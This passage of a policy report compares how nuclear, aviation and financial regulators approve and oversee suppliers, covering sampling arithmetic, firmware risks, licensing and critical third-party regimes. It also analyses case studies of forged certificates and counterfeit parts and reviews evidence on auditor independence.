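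The NRC (2026) replied on 27 August that the table does not cover commercial-grade surveys. An operator that relies on a survey report as its objective evidence of quality must keep the report as a lifetime record. NUPIC had also asked whether records showing that someone had reviewed and accepted the survey would be enough. The NRC said no, because those records are not evidence of quality from the supplier. The letter doesn't mention summaries, but a summary written by the operator would probably fail for the same reason.

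An operator can throw away an audit report on a nuclear supplier sooner than a survey report on a commercial one, because the survey report may be the only proof that a particular property of the part was under control. If relay housings start cracking 15 years after installation, engineers will want to know whether the surveyors looked at the plastic, and they couldn't learn that from a signed form marked only "survey accepted".

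### How many units to test

Testing every relay is sometimes impractical, and a test that destroys the relay can only cover a sample. The NRC allows statistical sampling if the units come from a controlled batch, which means the factory made them to the same specification under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. A survey or a documented history of good deliveries and test results can establish this. Without batch control, the dedicator may have to test each item.

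The arithmetic for a sample with no failures is simple. Suppose a fraction *p* of the relays is defective. The chance that one randomly chosen relay passes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with confidence *C* that the defect rate is below *p*, the dedicator needs this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

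To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the relays are defective, the dedicator must test 59 relays and find no defects. A 1% limit requires 299 relays, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The 95% means that if 5% of the relays were defective, a random sample of 59 would include at least one defective relay about 95% of the time. Allowing one failure at the 5% limit raises the required sample to 93.

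A production run of 10,000 relays could meet the 5% limit and still contain 400 defective ones. Most plants also buy far fewer relays, and for small batches the formula overestimates how many tests are needed. In a batch of 100 with 5 defective relays, testing 45 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the defective ones. An operator that buys 20 relays for a safety system would do better to test all of them, at least if the test doesn't damage them.

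The formula also depends on three assumptions:

- **The sample is random.** If the tester takes every relay from the top box and the factory changed its plastic halfway through the order, the sample may contain only the old plastic.
- **Defects are independent.** One badly adjusted machine can spoil a whole afternoon's production, so 59 relays from the same morning provide less evidence than the formula implies.
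- **The test detects the defect.** If it catches only half of the defective relays, the dedicator needs 119 passes instead of 59. If it can't detect the defect at all, no number of passes will help.

### Software and digital devices

All three assumptions can hold for a mechanical part, but the second fails for software. Every copy of a program has the same errors, so running one test on 59 copies is little better than running it on one. Testing one copy thoroughly is also difficult. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers can receive about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take over 500,000 years to try at a million tests a second. Redundancy also offers less protection, because two safety systems that use the same program can fail at the same time.

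The buyer may not know that a device contains software. Poore, Nack and colleagues, in *NUREG/CR-7273*, a research report for the NRC, define an embedded digital device as a component that needs software, or firmware or logic developed with software, and sits inside other equipment to carry out a safety function. The NRC's *RIS 2016-05* (2016) counts programmable logic chips as firmware. These chips can replace older circuits without changing the equipment's appearance.

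According to AZZ/NLI's *Report of potential 10CFR Part 21, Allen Bradley Timing Relay Model 700RTC* (2016), the relay's manufacturer replaced an obsolete chip with a programmable one in 2009 or 2010 without announcing the change or changing the part number. The relay looked the same, and its data sheet still listed it as "solid state". AZZ/NLI, which dedicates commercial parts for nuclear plants, kept dedicating the relay and concluded in April 2015 that the problem was reportable. By then it had supplied relays from the affected period to 12 named plants and two other customers.

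AZZ/NLI tested a sensible set of critical characteristics, including pick-up and drop-out voltage, operation at low and high voltage, insulation resistance, dimensions, and a time delay adjustable from 2 to 120 seconds. These tests were unlikely to reveal the new chip, because the relay still worked. Opening a relay and comparing its circuit board with the original would have revealed it.

The company then checked the chip's program, with satisfactory results, and tested the relay's resistance to electrical interference. With the timing circuit running, interference on the power line at certain frequencies made some contacts chatter (open and close rapidly). Adding a magnetic core to the power line solved this. The results show that a relay could pass dedication with an untested weakness, but not that the new chip caused the chatter, because AZZ/NLI did not report the same test on the older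 design. AZZ/NLI couldn't say whether the weakness created a substantial safety hazard because it didn't know how the plants were using the relays.

Dedicators therefore need evidence about how a company develops and changes its software. EPRI groups characteristics into physical, performance and dependability. Dependability matters most here because it includes the quality of the development process, which nobody can measure on the finished device. EPRI recommends combining testing, analysis, vendor assessments and a careful review of operating experience. NRC training slides list obtaining detailed design information as an additional challenge with digital equipment, and a manufacturer that sells few units to nuclear plants has little reason to share its source code. A buyer of AI accelerators would face similar difficulty getting design information about the firmware.

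The nuclear industry has accepted commercial parts by using certification work that other industries already pay for. Makers of safety equipment for refineries and chemical plants often have independent bodies certify their products against IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The certifier examines the development process, the failure analysis, the tests and the control of changes, and assigns a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. For equipment that rarely has to act, level 3 means failing between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands.

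NEI wrote guidance on using these certificates in dedication, and the NRC endorsed it in 2022. The certificate can replace the dedicator's own survey as evidence of dependability. The dedicator still has to confirm that the certifier is accredited, verify the physical and performance characteristics, and follow any manufacturer limits on the device's use. The certificate covers only particular versions of the hardware and software. If a manufacturer changes a chip without changing the part number, as Allen-Bradley did, the buyer could receive a device that the certificate doesn't cover.

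## When does the state license or certify the supplier itself?

American nuclear operators approve their own suppliers, and the NRC inspects only a few of those suppliers each year. Some other authorities examine suppliers directly. China licenses companies that make nuclear safety equipment, and aviation authorities approve companies that design, build and repair aircraft. In finance, European and British supervisors have recently gained powers over the cloud companies that banks depend on.

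### Chinese licences for nuclear equipment

The *Regulation on the Supervision and Management of Civil Nuclear Safety Equipment* (2007), Decree 500 of China's State Council, covers equipment that performs a nuclear safety function and appears in an official catalogue. It requires separate licences for design, manufacture, installation and non-destructive testing (checking parts for flaws without damaging them, for example with ultrasound). Repairs done away from the plant fall under the manufacturing rules.

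An applicant must have at least five years of related or similar work experience, suitable premises, qualified staff and a quality assurance programme. If it wants to manufacture or install equipment, it must also build a representative mock-up. The regulator has 45 working days to decide, not counting the time its experts spend on the technical review. The experts read the documents, hold discussions and inspect the site, according to Code of China's *HAF 601-2008* (2008), an English version of the implementing rule.

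China's National Nuclear Safety Administration issues narrow licences for civilian nuclear safety equipment. In June 2026 it renewed 12 of them, held by ten organisations, until 30 June 2031. The licence text, *各单位民用核安全设备许可证* (2026), allows Yangzhou Huayu to make pressed stainless-steel pipe elbows for the highest safety class, but only up to a nominal diameter of 500 mm and at three named addresses. Zhejiang Jindun holds separate licences to design and manufacture fans. A company has to apply again to change the kind or scope of its work.

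Licences last five years, and a company must apply for renewal six months before expiry. If the regulator has not decided by the expiry date, the renewal counts as approved. This protects the company from official delays, but an overworked regulator could let a licence continue without properly re-examining the company.

Decree 500 also bans anyone from giving work that requires a licence to an unlicensed company, so the supplier needs a licence even if the customer's contract doesn't mention one. Individual welders and testing staff need certificates too. Under the 2019 rules for testing staff from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment (*民用核安全设备无损检验人员资格管理规定*), the nuclear safety regulator organises the examinations and issues the certificates.

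Foreign suppliers register with the regulator instead of obtaining a Chinese licence. They must hold any qualification that their own country's nuclear regulator requires and use proven technology. Cisema's *HAF 604 Certification for Nuclear Safety Equipment & Components*, a consultancy's guide to registration, describes a technical review and a factory inspection, which the authorities may waive. Imported equipment must then pass a safety inspection and a separate merchandise inspection. Customs took over the merchandise inspection under *国务院关于修改部分行政法规的决定* (2019), a decision by China's State Council that amended 49 regulations.

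Inspectors may enter a supplier's premises, question its staff and copy its records. Unlicensed work carries a fine of 500,000 to 1 million yuan, roughly US$70,000 to US$140,000, and the regulator also confiscates any illegal income. A large manufacturer could easily afford the fine, but losing its licence would stop it from selling the equipment to any Chinese plant.

The operator must still approve the supplier's quality plan for each project, supervise manufacture and accept the finished equipment. The *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, as translated by Lexis China, gives operators overall responsibility for safety and suppliers "corresponding responsibility" for what they provide.

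The regulator began revising its general quality assurance rule for nuclear power plants in March 2026, according to Cisema's *China Signals Nuclear Market Expansion with HAF003 QA Reform*. The revision is separate from Decree 500, and the existing rule applies until the regulator issues a new one.

### Design, production and replacement parts in aviation

Aviation authorities approve the design and the manufacturer separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once an applicant shows that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets the airworthiness standards. A company that wants to build to this design then applies for a production certificate. The FAA examines the company's quality system, including how it controls its suppliers and what it does with parts that don't conform.

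Most of those suppliers don't need their own FAA approval. A company that makes brackets for an aircraft manufacturer works under that manufacturer's production certificate, and the manufacturer has to make sure the brackets conform. The FAA can still inspect the bracket maker because the manufacturer must allow inspections at its suppliers' facilities. So a private company approves most of the suppliers below the aircraft manufacturer, much as in American nuclear power.

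But a company that wants to sell replacement parts directly to airlines, such as a fuel pump that competes with the original maker's, will normally need a parts manufacturer approval, which covers both the part's design and its production. The company can show that its design is identical to the approved one, perhaps because it has a licence from the original maker. Otherwise it must submit tests and calculations. Measuring an original pump would reveal its dimensions but might not reveal how the maker heat-treated the shaft.

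The exceptions include standard parts, such as bolts made to a published specification. The FAA also sets minimum performance standards for common equipment such as seat belts and radios, and authorises companies to make equipment that meets them. That authorisation does not cover installation, so someone still has to show that a radio works safely in a particular aircraft.

In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves design organisations, while national authorities approve most manufacturers. For replacement parts, the EU usually requires separate approvals for the part's design and for its manufacturer, whereas the United States has a single approval. The EU and the United States accept many of each other's approvals under a bilateral agreement, so companies avoid some repeated examinations.

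### How a repair station is controlled

Suppose the airline's fuel pump needs an overhaul. The airline can send it to a repair station, a maintenance company that the FAA has certified. To get its certificate, the company gives the FAA its repair and quality manuals, its training programme, a description of its premises and a list of the work it plans to contract out. The FAA inspects the company and issues ratings that limit what it may work on. A company rated only for instruments could not overhaul the pump.

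The repair station must have the tools, technical data and trained people for each job. If the pump has been in an accident, staff must look for hidden damage before they start. They use calibrated instruments, and an authorised person approves the pump for return to service after a final inspection. The station keeps the records for at least two years. If it finds a serious failure or defect, it has 96 hours to report it to the FAA.

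The repair station can send the pump's motor to a specialist only if the FAA has approved contracting out that kind of work. If the specialist has no certificate, it must follow a quality system equivalent to the repair station's, and the repair station must stay in charge of the work and check the motor before releasing it. The contract must also let the FAA inspect the specialist's work.

A certificate for a repair station in the United States has no expiry date, although the FAA can suspend or revoke it. A repair station abroad first receives a certificate for up to 12 months, which the FAA can renew for 24 months at a time. European maintenance approvals have no fixed expiry date, but the authority must normally complete a full cycle of checks every 24 months.

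An airline can't rely on a maintenance company's FAA certificate alone. It remains responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness and must monitor whether its maintenance programme is effective, including the work it contracts out. An American airline may even use maintenance companies that have no certificate, under its own maintenance programme. The airline's supervision is then the main check on the work.

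### Company employees who act for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate some of these checks to private people and organisations. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. They may approve test results, find that a design meets the rules, or issue the airworthiness certificate for a newly built aircraft.

Delegation helps because the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to check every drawing and test, and the company's engineers know the design best. The main objection is that these employees are judging the company that pays them. An engineer who refuses to approve a test may delay a delivery worth millions of dollars, and the managers affected by the delay may later decide whether to promote that engineer.

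Congress responded to this objection in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It required the FAA to approve individual members of these units and made it unlawful for company managers to interfere with their work. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, less than two years after a door plug blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight, the FAA let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

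Alternating weeks lets the FAA check the delegated work by comparing what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's employees find. The comparison is easier for routine inspections of similar aircraft than for a judgement about a new design. If a company engineer wrongly accepts an assumption about how pilots will react to a fault, every aircraft built to that design will have the same problem.

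### Supervising the companies that banks depend on

Banks have less influence over their biggest technology suppliers than airlines have over repair shops. A small bank can't realistically audit a global cloud company's data centres or threaten to switch providers at short notice. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors examine such a company on behalf of the whole market.

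Three EU bodies, which supervise banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. Each designated company then gets a Lead Overseer from one of the three, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The decision rests on four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services
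- how important the financial companies that rely on it are
- how far those companies depend on it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

The third criterion matters for sub-tier suppliers. Two banks that use different software companies may unknowingly depend on the same cloud, because both companies run on it. To find such links, the authorities started with registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed the suppliers and gave them a chance to object.

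The authorities published the first list, which names 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports the same number.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services, software and computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
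| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

Designation differs from a licence because these companies did not have to prove their competence before selling to banks, and most were selling to them long before DORA existed. However, financial companies can keep using a designated company based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation.

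The Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate a company, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the penalty would be about €2.7 million a day and could total roughly €500 million, or 0.5% of a year's turnover.

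The penalty does not apply to a company for rejecting a recommendation. The company has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't, and the Lead Overseer can publicise an inadequate answer. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial companies to suspend or end their use of the service. Supervisors would probably hesitate to do this to a large cloud company, since a hurried move to another supplier could cause the disruption they want to prevent.

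### The British version

In Britain, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", usually on the regulators' recommendation. It may do so only if it believes a failure or disruption in a company's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the process as more flexible than DORA's because the timings are indicative and suppliers have more opportunity to discuss a possible designation.

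The process was also slow. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, and MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that it was about to complete its first year with no designations, despite warnings from lawmakers. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted services at several British banks.

The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names companies in the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee them. This oversight covers only the systemic services these companies provide to finance, and there is no legal limit on further designations, according to HM Treasury's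 *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

The companies must report serious incidents, test their resilience and map the supply chains behind their systemic services. They must also assess their own compliance, with an interim assessment due within three months of designation. The first four companies' interim assessments are due in mid-October 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the regime works.

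British regulators can give a designated company binding directions, whereas a Lead Overseer in the EU can only make recommendations. The British regulators can't fine the company, but they can publicly censure it, place conditions on its services to financial companies, or stop it from providing them.

Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), a British parliamentary committee has said that as financial companies use more AI, the government may need to designate specific AI firms. The government has not yet designated any.

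### What direct approval gains and costs

The clearest advantage of direct state oversight is that it doesn't depend on any one customer's contract or bargaining power. A Chinese pump maker must have a licence even if its customer writes a poor contract, and the FAA can stop a repair station from working for all its customers at once. Financial supervisors can ask a cloud company questions that it might refuse to answer for a small bank. A supplier can also go through one thorough examination instead of dozens of similar ones. American nuclear operators get some of this benefit by sharing audits, but their joint auditors can't fine a supplier or ban it from the market.

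Regulators need staff who understand the suppliers' work to make these decisions well. Automatic renewal in China and delegation in American aviation reduce regulators' workload but weaken the independent examination that gives an approval its value. The EU charges designated companies for their oversight, which helps fund the work but does not provide experts on cloud computing. Limiting supervision to a few companies is probably more effective, although it leaves out smaller suppliers that may be critical to a single bank.

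Licensing also makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. China requires five years' experience, which excludes start-ups however good their engineers are, and a mock-up and a quality programme are hardest to afford for a company with few orders. Designation in finance avoids this problem because a new supplier can start selling without permission, but supervisors usually examine a company only after banks depend on it.

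Operators may also check less carefully once the state has approved a supplier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 unfit companies want to sell a part, and operators acting alone would reject 50 of them. The state then introduces a licence and rejects 60. If operators keep checking, and their checks work equally well on the 40 companies the regulator missed, 20 get through. If operators trust the licence and stop checking, all 40 get through, which is only slightly better than the 50 that would get through without a licence.

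China and the aviation authorities try to prevent this by keeping the operator responsible. The Treasury says that financial companies must still manage the risks from their suppliers, and British rules forbid a designated supplier from implying that regulators have endorsed it. These duties help only if somebody checks that operators fulfil them. A regulator that licenses suppliers therefore still has to inspect operators' purchasing, and may have fewer people to do it.

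Direct approval is easiest to justify when many operators depend on the same few suppliers and can't examine them properly, as with banks and cloud companies. The case is weaker for a part made for a single plant, because the operator knows best what that part has to do. There is little evidence on which system results in fewer bad parts, because industries that approve suppliers differently also differ in many other ways.

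The table compares the main approvals and designations.

| Who | For what | By whom | For how long | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear equipment company | Designing, making, installing or testing listed equipment | National Nuclear Safety Administration | 5 years, renewable | Fine; suspension or loss of licence |
| Foreign nuclear supplier to China | The same work, through registration | National Nuclear Safety Administration | 5 years, renewable | Fine; loss of registration |
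| US aircraft manufacturer | Building to an approved design | FAA | No fixed expiry | Civil penalty; suspension or revocation |
| US maker of replacement parts | Designing and making a particular part | FAA | No fixed expiry | Civil penalty; withdrawal of approval |
| US-certified repair station | Maintenance within its ratings | FAA | No fixed expiry in the US; 12 months abroad, then 24-month renewals | Civil penalty; suspension or revocation |
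| European aircraft manufacturer or maintenance company | Production or maintenance within its approved scope | National authority or EASA | No fixed expiry | Limitation, suspension or revocation |
| Critical technology supplier in the EU | Designated for oversight, with no licence needed | The three European Supervisory Authorities | List updated yearly | Daily penalty for obstruction; orders to financial companies to stop using it |
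| Critical third party in the UK | Designated for oversight, with no licence needed | Treasury | Until the Treasury removes the designation | Public censure; conditions or a ban on serving financial companies |

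## Why have approved suppliers delivered bad parts?

Both operator-approved and state-approved suppliers have delivered bad parts. Investigators have documented several cases in enough detail to show which check should have caught the fault. Some suppliers forged documents to get past the checks, but the best-known recent case in aviation involved no fraud.

### South Korea's forged certificates

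In November 2012 the South Korean government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates for commercial parts in nuclear plants. The certificates covered 7,682 items delivered since 2003, including fuses, switches and cooling fans. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which runs the country's reactors, had installed more than 5,000 of them, nearly all in two reactors at Yeonggwang. It shut both reactors to replace the parts.

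KHNP learned of the forgeries from an outside informant. The certificates were supposed to show that an independent organisation had tested the parts. KHNP's staff relied on them for almost ten years, when they could have sent a sample of the certificates to that organisation and asked whether they were genuine.

In May 2013, an anonymous tip led the nuclear regulator to a more dangerous forgery, this time of test results for control cables. These cables carry signals to safety equipment and must keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. The cable maker had hired a South Korean testing company, which sent some of the tests to a laboratory in Canada. When samples failed, the testing company changed the results to passes.

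The cables were in four reactors. The regulator ordered two to shut down, kept a third closed after maintenance, and delayed the start of the fourth. The first three restarted with new cables in January 2014. By October 2013, prosecutors had indicted 100 people over corruption in the nuclear industry.

Here the forgery affected product qualification, so a cable could match the tested sample exactly and still fail in an accident. The cable maker paid the tester, and KHNP had no contract with the Canadian laboratory. An engineering company was supposed to review the test report, but prosecutors accused some of its employees of taking part in the forgery. If the laboratory had sent its results directly to KHNP, altering them would have been much harder.

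### Irregular records at Creusot Forge

Creusot Forge makes large steel parts for nuclear reactors and belonged to the French reactor builder Areva. In late 2014 a fault was found in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, asked Areva to review the quality of the forge's work and later to include older parts. In April 2016, according to ASN, Areva reported previously unnoticed irregularities in the records of about 400 parts made since 1965, of which about fifty appeared to be in service in French plants.

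Records at Areva's Creusot Forge contained inconsistencies, changes and omissions. ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva’s Creusot Forge plant* (2016) explains that the forge had withheld some information about heat treatment, mechanical tests and chemical analyses from its customer and from ASN. A customer who only reviewed the file that came with a part might not have noticed this, but had a better chance if it visited the forge and compared that file with the forge's own records.

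People had known for years that the forge had quality problems. In December 2005 ASN wrote to EDF, which operates France's reactors, about manufacturing irregularities there and urged it to monitor the forge closely, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A later audit by the inspection company Lloyd's Register Apave counted more than 40 adverse quality findings each year from 2011 to 2014, the journalist De Clercq reported. The forge still kept supplying parts. ASN eventually asked EDF to analyse why its monitoring of the supplier had failed.

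ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* lists 87 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors and 20 affecting equipment for Flamanville. ASN looked first at the 23 cases that seemed most important for safety and concluded that 21 of them did not compromise the equipment. Of the other two, it was still assessing a steam generator at Bugey and had suspended the test certificate of one at Fessenheim, where the reactor stayed shut until 2018.

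ASN then had EDF check the records of every part the forge had made for its operating reactors. ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) reports that the checks for the first twelve reactors found 601 deviations from technical, contractual or internal requirements, and that each reactor needed ASN's permission to restart. Staff eventually analysed 1,925 records, according to World Nuclear News' *Review of Le Creusot records passes milestone*. ASN's annual report for 2018 says that its examination had found no deviation requiring repair or immediate replacement.

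The forge had also supplied foreign plants. In an interim defect report in December 2016, Areva's American subsidiary told the NRC that the anomalies did not appear to create a substantial safety hazard, but that the evaluation would take until the following June. Inspectors from six countries visited the forge that winter. Production for French plants stopped in late 2016, and ASN (2018) allowed it to resume in January 2018 on condition that the work was under surveillance. ASN also told operators to account for possible fraud when monitoring their suppliers.

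### The Boeing door plug

In the case of the 737-9 door plug, Boeing's inspectors caught the supplier's mistake, but the repair led to a worse one. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit. Spirit AeroSystems made the plug and installed it in a fuselage it built in Kansas. When the fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, inspectors found badly installed rivets, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*.

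Spirit employees replaced the rivets at Boeing's factory on 19 September 2023. Someone had to remove four bolts to open the plug for them, and nobody put the bolts back. On 5 January 2024 the plug blew out of the aircraft about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. OPB (2025) reported that the two seats closest to the hole were empty. The FAA then grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

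Boeing had a procedure for removing parts, meant to ensure that workers reinstalled the bolts. The workers did not follow it, and Boeing kept no record of who had worked on the plug. Because no record showed that the plug had been opened, nothing prompted inspectors to check that it had been closed properly. Only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had removed a plug before, according to Good Morning America.

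The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the door plug blowout on inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with its removal procedure (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). A better audit of Spirit's factory might have prevented the bad rivets, but it would not have found the missing bolts, because they went missing at Boeing.

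### The AOG Technics fraud

AOG Technics was a British broker that bought and sold aircraft engine parts. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran it from his home in Surrey, and it had no factory to audit. Aviation authorities generally approve the companies that make and repair parts but not the brokers who trade in them.

Between January 2019 and July 2023 the company sold more than 60,000 parts with forged release certificates, the documents that confirm a part is airworthy. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how Zamora altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented sales and quality managers to sign the company's documents.

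AOG Technics sold the parts for £6.9 million in total, or about £115 each. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) notes that the company sold many of them in bulk. A buyer has little incentive to investigate the history of such a cheap part. The customers included repair companies and other parts suppliers, so an airline could receive an AOG part without dealing with AOG.

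The fraud ended when an airline asked the engine manufacturer Safran whether a part was genuine, and Safran recognised that the certificate was fake. British, American and European authorities then issued alerts covering all parts from AOG. Airlines grounded aircraft, and they and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million or more, nearly six times what the parts had cost. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to four years and eight months.

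### Counterfeit parts in American nuclear plants

The NRC's Inspector General published two reports on counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items in February 2022. A counterfeit item imitates a genuine product without the legal right to do so. A fraudulent item is misrepresented in order to deceive, for example with a false certificate, so the AOG parts would count as fraudulent even if some were physically sound. A suspect item may be counterfeit or fraudulent, but nobody has confirmed it.

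The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022) sampled one plant in each of the NRC's four regions. It found nine internal reports about counterfeit or fraudulent items, and in three of these the plant had confirmed that such items were in use. Three of the four operators did not track these items in the systems they use to record and correct problems.

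An NRC official also told the investigators about an emergency water pump whose shaft snapped very soon after entering service. The operator found that the shaft was counterfeit but did not report it to the NRC, because its compliance manager believed that Part 21, the defect-reporting rule, no longer applied once a part was in service. A separate rule covers failures during operation, but the official said it would have required a report only if both pumps had failed. Other plants with shafts from the same source may therefore have received no warning.

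The NRC corrected this misunderstanding in December 2024. It told operators that they must still evaluate defects under Part 21 when they report under another rule, and that the report must include the information Part 21 requires. The agency had started revising Part 21 to make it clearer, but dropped the revision in 2016 to reduce its workload.

Nobody knows how many counterfeit parts are in American nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2022) says there were too few data for a valid estimate. Industry organisations had reported fewer than ten potential cases since 2016. Staff at the US Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, which are not NRC-licensed power plants, estimated that they had found more than 100 such items in fiscal year 2021 alone. The two figures are hard to compare because the facilities and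 their reporting rules differ.

The NRC was also slow to pass on what it knew. A Florida utility found counterfeit circuit breakers in February 2021, and the manufacturer confirmed that someone was illegally producing breakers under its name. The NRC alerted foreign regulators that August but had still not published an information notice for American plants when the audit came out. Fifteen of the 34 NRC staff the auditors asked did not know the agency's position on counterfeit items. Inspectors at operating plants had no instructions to look for counterfeits.

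In *Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry*, Dorman (2022) replied for the NRC that there was no evidence that counterfeit items had adversely challenged reactor safety. He argued that plants have several layers of protection, so a failure caused by one of these items would increase the overall risk only slightly. This is reasonable for a single bad part, but less convincing if an operator buys the shafts for both of its emergency pumps from the same counterfeiter. The evidence Dorman relied on also came from a system in which most operators in the sample did not track counterfeits.

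The audit made eight recommendations, including defining counterfeit items, training inspectors and setting up a process for sharing information. The NRC says the Inspector General closed all of them in July 2024. In March 2026 the Inspector General's website still listed at least one as "Open: Resolved". That page is probably out of date, because the entry describes the work as done. None of the recommendations would require operators to report every counterfeit part they find.

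### What the cases prove

| Case | How long the fault went unnoticed | How it came to light | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean parts certificates | Up to 9 years | An informant | Asking the issuer whether the certificates were genuine |
| Creusot Forge | Up to about 50 years | A review prompted by a fault in a different part | Comparing the customer's file with the forge's own records |
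| Boeing door plug | 3½ months | An accident | Recording the removal and inspecting the plug afterwards |
| AOG Technics | Up to 4½ years | An airline's question to the manufacturer | Asking the manufacturer sooner |
| Counterfeit pump shaft | A very short time in service | The shaft snapped | Testing the material before installation |

Routine supplier audits uncovered none of these faults. But the cases were selected because they are failures, so they don't show that audits never work. When auditors find a faulty gauge and the supplier replaces it, there is no scandal and usually no public investigation. The cases also leave out any undiscovered forgeries. For both reasons, they can't show how often approved suppliers deliver bad parts.

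The South Korean government later checked about 22,000 test certificates from 20 operating reactors and found that 277, or about 1.3%, were forged. This gives a better idea of how common forgery was, but it doesn't show how many parts were bad. A part with a forged certificate may work perfectly, as ASN's findings on Creusot suggest, but the operator no longer has evidence that it does and may have to shut down a reactor while it checks.

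The cases show that checks can fail together when they rely on the same document. Suppose three people each miss one forged certificate in ten. If their checks are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if the receiving inspector, the auditor and the regulator only read the same certificate, a forgery that fools one of them will probably fool the others, and close to one in ten could get through. Replacing one of these readings with a call to the issuer or a test of the part would help more than adding a fourth reader.

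### Do audits and certification improve quality?

Researchers have studied certification and auditing more systematically in other industries. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with a matched group that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. However, well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and the study did not measure whether the adopters' products had fewer defects.

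The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

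Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of their false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants modestly reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations. Better auditors probably don't explain the improvement in reporting, because the researchers found a similar difference when they compared the same auditing firms' work under the two systems.

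The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the fee and how much from the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's design process. If an auditor wrongly approves how a company develops software, a second auditor may have no simple reading to compare with the first auditor's.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before or had less training. The study was observational, so supplier-paid audits may have reported fewer violations partly because better factories are more willing to pay for them.

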